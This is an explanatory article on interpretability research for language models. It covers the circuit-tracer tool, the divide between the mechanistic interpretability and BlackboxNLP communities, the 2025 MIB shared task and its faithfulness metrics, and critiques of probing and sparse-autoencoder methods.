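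By 2025 the tools had become much easier to use. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library that takes a single prompt and draws a graph of the features that led to the model's next word. Three of the paper's four authors list the AI company Anthropic as their affiliation. The library gets the features from transcoders, networks that imitate parts of the model while keeping only a few features active at a time. Users can label and group the features, then change one to check whether the output responds as expected from the graph. In one example, "The keys on the cabinet", a feature in Google's small Gemma 2 model appears to respond to plural subjects.

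The library handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools of this kind, and people can use it through a website without writing code. Its graphs have two serious limitations. They take the attention pattern as given, so they often can't show why a head attended to one word rather than another. The transcoders also imitate the model imperfectly, and whatever they miss goes into "error" nodes that nobody can interpret, which sometimes account for a large share of the graph.

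### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Nanda, Conmy and the Anthropic researchers belong to a community that grew up separately from BlackboxNLP. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, presented at the 2024 workshop, argue that this history explains why people can't agree on what "mechanistic interpretability" means. They count four uses:

- narrow technical: explaining a network through the causal mechanisms inside it
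- broad technical: any study of a model's internals
- narrow cultural: anything produced by the mechanistic interpretability community
- broad cultural: all interpretability research, especially on language models

Geiger and colleagues' swaps count as mechanistic under the first meaning but not the third, while a plain linear probe by someone from the mechanistic community counts under the third but not the first.

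Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, while studying image networks at OpenAI. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which then dominated interpretability in computer vision. The distinction made sense in that field, but by the time Olah and colleagues turned to language models in 2021, after moving to Anthropic, language researchers had already spent years studying attention heads, individual neurons and interventions.

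This led to complaints that newcomers kept rediscovering old work. Yonatan Belinkov wrote in 2023 that one paper failed to engage with "a large body of work" from the previous five years, and Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". The complaint is fair in the case of activation patching. Nanda's popular 2022 guide credited the technique to a paper from that year, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first uses on neural networks to two 2020 papers, by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues, one of which appeared at BlackboxNLP. The complaint would be unfair if applied to all the newer work. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that the research on induction heads, which act together to continue a repeated pattern, went beyond earlier studies of single heads. They also note that many language researchers had no idea the other community existed.

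### Why the mechanistic side stayed away

Many people in the mechanistic community came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether. They joined because of the argument that language models might threaten humanity's existence and that understanding the models might reduce the risk. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, chat servers and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Some opposed publishing at all because they thought it could speed up dangerous capabilities. In the 2022 guide, Nanda declined to define the field strictly and wrote that it "feels distinct", pointing to its culture and "research taste". The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) gave a more definite aim, "reverse engineering the algorithms implemented by neural networks", and acknowledged that industry and academia were using different terms and notation.

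BlackboxNLP's organisers tried to close the gap by inviting mechanistic researchers onto their 2023 panel, which discussed the divide openly. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda conceded there that the mechanistic community had become interested in peer-reviewed machine learning conferences but not in the specialist language venues. One deterrent had been ACL's preprint rule, which stopped authors from posting a paper under their own names from a month before the submission deadline until the decision. This was awkward for people used to sharing results immediately. ACL dropped the rule in early 2024.

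In their slides for the 2024 workshop, Saphra and Wiegreffe still reported that mechanistic researchers "rarely attend" BlackboxNLP or the ACL conferences "despite outreach". They give no attendance figures, and the proceedings suggest a more mixed record. Nanda's Othello paper appeared in the same year as the panel, Conmy's paper in 2024, and Anthropic's library in 2025. Geiger and Saphra also took part in the ICML workshop, Geiger as an organiser and Saphra as a panellist.

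The separate venues have still done well. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, hosted that first workshop in July 2024, with 93 accepted papers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), its announcement, called it "a lagging indicator" of the field's academic legitimacy. The second, at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, drew more than 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. The third took place at ICML in Seoul in July 2026. BlackboxNLP has also grown, though from a smaller base, with 66 submissions in 2023 and 99 in 2025.

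The newer workshop's submission rules probably help explain its appeal. It has no archival proceedings and welcomes papers that ICML has already accepted or that NeurIPS is still reviewing (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026), so researchers can present there without giving up publication at a more prestigious venue. BlackboxNLP allows this only for its extended abstracts.

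The two communities still hold separate workshops, but they now study almost the same things. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited any work that helps people use a network's internal states to understand it. That scope is close to Saphra and Wiegreffe's broad technical definition and would include most probing papers. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the workshop's 2026 programme around a newer argument between "ambitious" researchers, who want to reverse-engineer networks, and "pragmatic" ones, who want whatever internal evidence helps with a practical problem. BlackboxNLP has also moved closer, basing its 2025 shared task on a mechanistic interpretability benchmark, as described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

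### Does anyone else use the research?

One complaint about both communities is that their findings rarely help anyone build a better model. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *From Insights to Actions*. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, starting from everything published at ACL and EMNLP from 2018 to 2023, and surveyed 138 people in the field. They counted all interpretability and analysis research at those two conferences but left out BlackboxNLP, so their results are at best indirect evidence about the workshop.

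Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, and a random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a random machine translation paper from the same year. Of the survey respondents who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it had given them research ideas. But 28 of the 50 most-cited papers on other subjects showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that findings about how models work probably don't drive the most influential research in the field.

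Most respondents thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect lower than outsiders did. The sample is probably biased in the subfield's favor, since people who care about interpretability are more likely to answer a survey about it. This makes the insiders' lower ratings more informative.

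When Mosbach and colleagues asked what was missing, a quarter of the answers mentioned a big picture, and a tenth mentioned agreement on which methods to trust. BlackboxNLP's founders had made much the same complaint about the lack of agreement on methods after the first workshop.

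## Comparing methods under common rules, and repeating old results

The founders noticed that many of the 2018 submissions judged a new method of analysis by whether its results looked sensible. Alishahi and colleagues accepted this as a first step, but pointed out that an explanation people find convincing may not be the real reason for the model's decision. They called for standard datasets and "formal shared or unshared tasks". In a shared task, teams apply their methods to the same data and the organisers score them the same way.

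In 2020 the organisers tried something looser, a "shared interpretation mission", which led to diagNNose, an open-source library for analysing activations. It helps people run the same methods but doesn't show which ones work. The contest the founders had in mind didn't take place until 2025.

### The 2025 contest

The organisers built the contest on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) had proposed in *MIB* because researchers kept comparing new methods with old ones by measures of their own choosing. The benchmark has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a model stores a particular piece of information.

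Both tracks draw on four tasks:

- completing a sentence with the right name, as in the Mary and John example
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- answering multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?")
- answering school science questions, in an easy set and a hard one

The second track adds questions about cities, such as which continent Paris is on. Every prompt has a fixed counterpart for patching, because the choice of counterpart largely determines what a method can find. Teams could develop their methods on public data, but the organisers ranked them on a private test set. For name completion, that set uses names that are not in the public data.

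The four models are GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). All are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and GPT-2 Small can do only the first of the four tasks.

### Scoring a circuit

To score a circuit, the benchmark patches every connection outside it with activations from the counterpart prompt and measures how much of the model's behaviour survives. This is the circuit's faithfulness:

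f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the gap between the scores for the two candidate answers, N is the whole network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which everything is patched. Suppose m is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", and it is 3 for the whole network, −3 for the empty circuit, and 1.5 for a circuit with 5% of the connections. That circuit's faithfulness is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75.

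Faithfulness can exceed 1. Some connections lower the score of the correct name, and a circuit that leaves them out may prefer "Mary" by 4.2 points, which gives 7.2 / 6 = 1.2. Whether that is good depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different aims, finding the parts that help with a task and finding all the parts that affect it, so they defined a score for each:

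CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Cₖ is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep at most a share k of the connections. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the average faithfulness over all sizes, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, and 0 is best. If faithfulness were 1.2 at every size, CPR would be 1.2 and CMD would be 0.2. In practice, the benchmark measures faithfulness at only a few sizes, from 0.1% upwards, and estimates both averages from those.

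A circuit can have a high CPR without resembling the model. Circuits with a CPR of 2.43 favor the right answer much more strongly than the model does, and by these formulas their CMD must be at least 1.43. A method can still do well on both scores because the benchmark builds different circuits for each. According to Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, the benchmark ranks connections by their signed scores for CPR and by the absolute values of those scores for CMD.

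Both measures also give most of their weight to large circuits, although the small ones are those a person might hope to understand. Sizes up to 10% make up only a tenth of the range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below 3% of the connections and everything above would get a CMD of 0.03, among the best scores in the contest.

### What the circuit teams achieved

The baseline was EAP-IG-inputs, the version of attribution patching that averages the slope between the two inputs. It had done best overall in Mueller and colleagues' own comparison and, surprisingly, had often beaten exact patching of every connection. On name completion, exact patching had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen. In a small network that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching identified the right connections less well than random scores did. They suggest that exact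 patching did poorly because it is so slow that it was run on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time when their effects may combine. The attribution methods share the second weakness, though.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods in another contest paper with the same main title. Their best entry, Hybrid-Ens, averages each connection's scores from three kinds of attribution patching and from edge pruning, a slower method that learns which connections to keep. Nikankin and colleagues kept the existing scoring method but changed how connections are chosen. They recomputed the baseline's scores on ten resamples of the data and found that 9.1% of GPT-2's connections on name completion switched between helping and hurting. They filtered out unstable connections, reserved a share of the circuit for connections that help, and used an optimisation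 program to choose the best connected set.

These are the private-test results for the three combinations that both teams entered, with the baseline scores that Mondorf and colleagues give:

| Model and task | Score | Baseline | Hybrid-Ens | Edge selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | CPR | 1.89 | 2.43 | 1.89 |
| | CMD | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Qwen, names | CPR | 1.73 | 1.88 | 1.71 |
| | CMD | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
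| Qwen, multiple choice | CPR | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.04 |
| | CMD | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Hybrid-Ens clearly improved CPR, which measures how well a method finds the parts of a model that help with the task, though mostly on GPT-2. Its average CMD, which measures how closely the parts it finds reproduce the full model's behavior, was the same as the baseline's.

In their findings paper, Arad and colleagues call the edge-selection entry's CMD scores "especially strong", which seems generous. For name completion, their table gives baseline CMDs of 0.03 for GPT-2 and 0.02 for Qwen, which Mondorf and colleagues list as public-test scores. The entry's small gains on those two models disappear when compared with the private-test figures above. The entry also did very poorly for Llama on multiple choice, with a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the baseline and 0.74 for random circuits.

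Nikankin and colleagues' most useful finding may be that their optimisation program produced circuits hardly more faithful than those from the usual greedy procedure, even though it was much better at maximising the total score of the chosen connections. They infer that the scores themselves are a poor guide to which connections matter.

A third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths through the network rather than single connections. On name completion, this worked well for GPT-2 (a CPR of 2.24) but badly for Qwen (0.35).

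### Locating a single piece of information

The second track tests claims such as "the model stores the carried 1 here". A team submits a featurizer, a function that re-expresses an activation in new dimensions, and says which of those dimensions hold the carried digit. The benchmark then runs the model on "17 + 25", replaces only those dimensions with their values from "30 + 47", which has no carry, and converts the result back into an activation. If the claim is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. In this track, faithfulness is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

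The strongest baseline was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activation from examples of what each swap should do. The only team to enter this track extended DAS in two ways. Its "non-linear" featurizer adds a small neural network during training, and its "orthogonal" featurizer adds only a function that squashes large values. The table gives the percentage of successful swaps in Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, as reported in Arad and colleagues' paper.

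| Information | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear | Plain neurons | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent | 75 | 84 | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| A city's country | 58 | 70 | 70 | 53 | 50 |
| A city's language | 63 | 72 | 72 | 58 | 55 |
| The carried 1 | 54 | 53 | – | 47 | 38 |
| The answer's letter | 94 | – | 95 | 86 | 80 |
| The answer's position | 77 | – | 81 | 66 | 58 |

The gains on cities are large, though the baseline scores differ between versions of the benchmark paper. In the first version, DAS scored 69, 54 and 60 on the same three rows. The new method gained nothing on addition, perhaps because there is no carrying step to find. Mueller and colleagues warn that the models may not add by carrying.

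The last two columns also drew attention because many researchers had hoped that the features of sparse autoencoders would match human concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a featurizer trained without labels to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time. Mueller and colleagues found that its features matched concepts no better than neurons, the plain dimensions of the activation, even though the same procedure selected the best dimensions in both cases. This is a fair test of whether the features match concepts a researcher already has in mind, but it doesn't test their other main use, which is finding things nobody thought to look for.

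### How much the contest settled

The contest received only four submissions, and some were connected to each other or to the organisers. Eight of the nine people who wrote the ensemble entry also worked on the featurizers. Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, who helped to organise the contest and create the benchmark, co-wrote the edge-selection entry. The private test set limits any advantage insiders had, but a contest with so few outsiders can't establish much about the field as a whole.

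The results table also has many empty cells. Hybrid-Ens has results for three of the eleven combinations of model and task, none of them with a model above half a billion parameters. Nobody compared how much computation the methods needed. The organisers have kept the leaderboard open to new entries.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a deeper objection to the second track. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible featurizer can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it. Roughly, if the activations at a layer still identify the input, and each possible output can be produced by some activation at that layer, the featurizer can identify the input and substitute an activation that produces the algorithm's answer. The featurizer is then computing the answer itself, as a probe can.

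They also showed this in practice by testing Pythia, a family of small open language models, on name completion. With a flexible featurizer, swaps succeeded 100% of the time in models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. With a featurizer limited to rotations, the success rate roughly followed the model's accuracy during training. This seems to favor simple featurizers, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't formally justify that preference.

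Their result has an important limit, because the flexible featurizer failed on names that were not in its training data. The proof guarantees that a perfect match exists, not that anyone can learn one that works on new examples, so testing on new examples offers some protection. The contest entries were also much simpler than the featurizers Sutter and colleagues used, and the more flexible of the two did no better on cities than the other, so the gains on cities are probably not just memorisation. Arad and colleagues still ask for more controls, and the obvious one is to train the same featurizers on a copy of Llama with random weights.

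### Repeating old results

For 2026 the organisers shifted their focus from new methods to replicating old findings. The workshop had included replication before. In 2018 Htut and colleagues repeated a study of a network that learns to parse sentences without being shown any parses. They corrected problems in the original experiment and still found that the network's parses matched those of linguists unusually well.

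BlackboxNLP's 2026 Reproducibility Challenge asked for such work under four themes:

- Baselines: does the result hold against better-tuned, more recent or deliberately trivial alternatives?
- Ablation: which parts of a method produce the gain?
- Generalizability: does the finding extend to other models, tasks or software?
- Benchmarking and evaluation: does it survive other measures, including whether people find the method useful?

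Submissions were due on 31 July 2026. The organisers encouraged negative results and said they wanted to enrich earlier work rather than question its validity. But some of the evidence they cite does give reason to doubt the validity of earlier work.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately run many tests without correcting for how many they ran. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem, and collect reports of probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches that produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM was an early case.

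Their remedy is a significance test. They apply a method to the trained network and to 100 randomised copies, and count how many copies do at least as well:

p = (1 + number of such copies) / 101

If no copy does as well, p is about 0.01. They tried this with linear probes on three tasks:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Result against randomised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer significantly better |
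| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers better |
| Where a named place is on the map | Pythia, 160 million parameters | Last layers clearly better |

On film reviews, every layer of BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, so the usual comparison would have counted them all as successes. The comparison with randomised copies doesn't show that BERT has no information about sentiment. The probes used 1,000 sentences and averaged the activations over all the words, and BERT's advantage over the randomised copies grew in the later layers. The results for place names were more encouraging. Much of the geographic information was already in the vectors for individual words, before any layer had processed them, but the trained layers added to it while randomised ones lost some.

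These experiments cover only probes and fairly small models. For causal methods, Méloux and colleagues rely on other people's studies and on a worked example, which shows a limitation of scores like CPR and CMD. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The output is still right if either unit is switched off on its own. "A alone", "B alone" and "both" are therefore all perfectly faithful circuits, and preferring the smallest still leaves two. To discover that the network has both routes, one has to set A and B individually and watch the output. Real networks often contain such backups, so a high faithfulness score shows that a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour but not that it is the only explanation.

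### Choosing better features

The organisers paired these warnings with a case in which more careful work showed that a method was better than it had seemed. The paper, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), is by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who have all helped to run the workshop. On an earlier benchmark, AxBench, sparse autoencoders had done poorly at steering, which here means amplifying a feature to make a model write about a chosen concept. Arad and colleagues suspected that people were picking the wrong features.

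Researchers usually choose a feature by the text that activates it, but a feature that responds to a word doesn't necessarily make the model produce that word. In Gemma-2, one feature in an early layer responds strongly to "primary". Amplifying it a little did nothing, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". Amplifying a feature in a later layer, associated with "hair", produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

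They tell the two kinds apart in advance by amplifying a feature once on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and checking whether the words associated with it become more likely. Features that pass this check are mostly in later layers, and few of them also respond strongly to the same words in the input.

| Steering method, Gemma-2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
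| Sparse autoencoder, rerun without the check | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, only features that pass | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published scores, but compared with their own rerun, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filter also seems to drop the concepts whose features fail, so the higher averages cover fewer concepts. The improvement is still real, and it made the method competitive with several that need labelled examples, but simply asking the model remains about twice as effective.

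Later work suggests that feature selection can improve further. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, taking only the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice. An autoencoder often splits one concept among several similar features, so including the similar ones may help.
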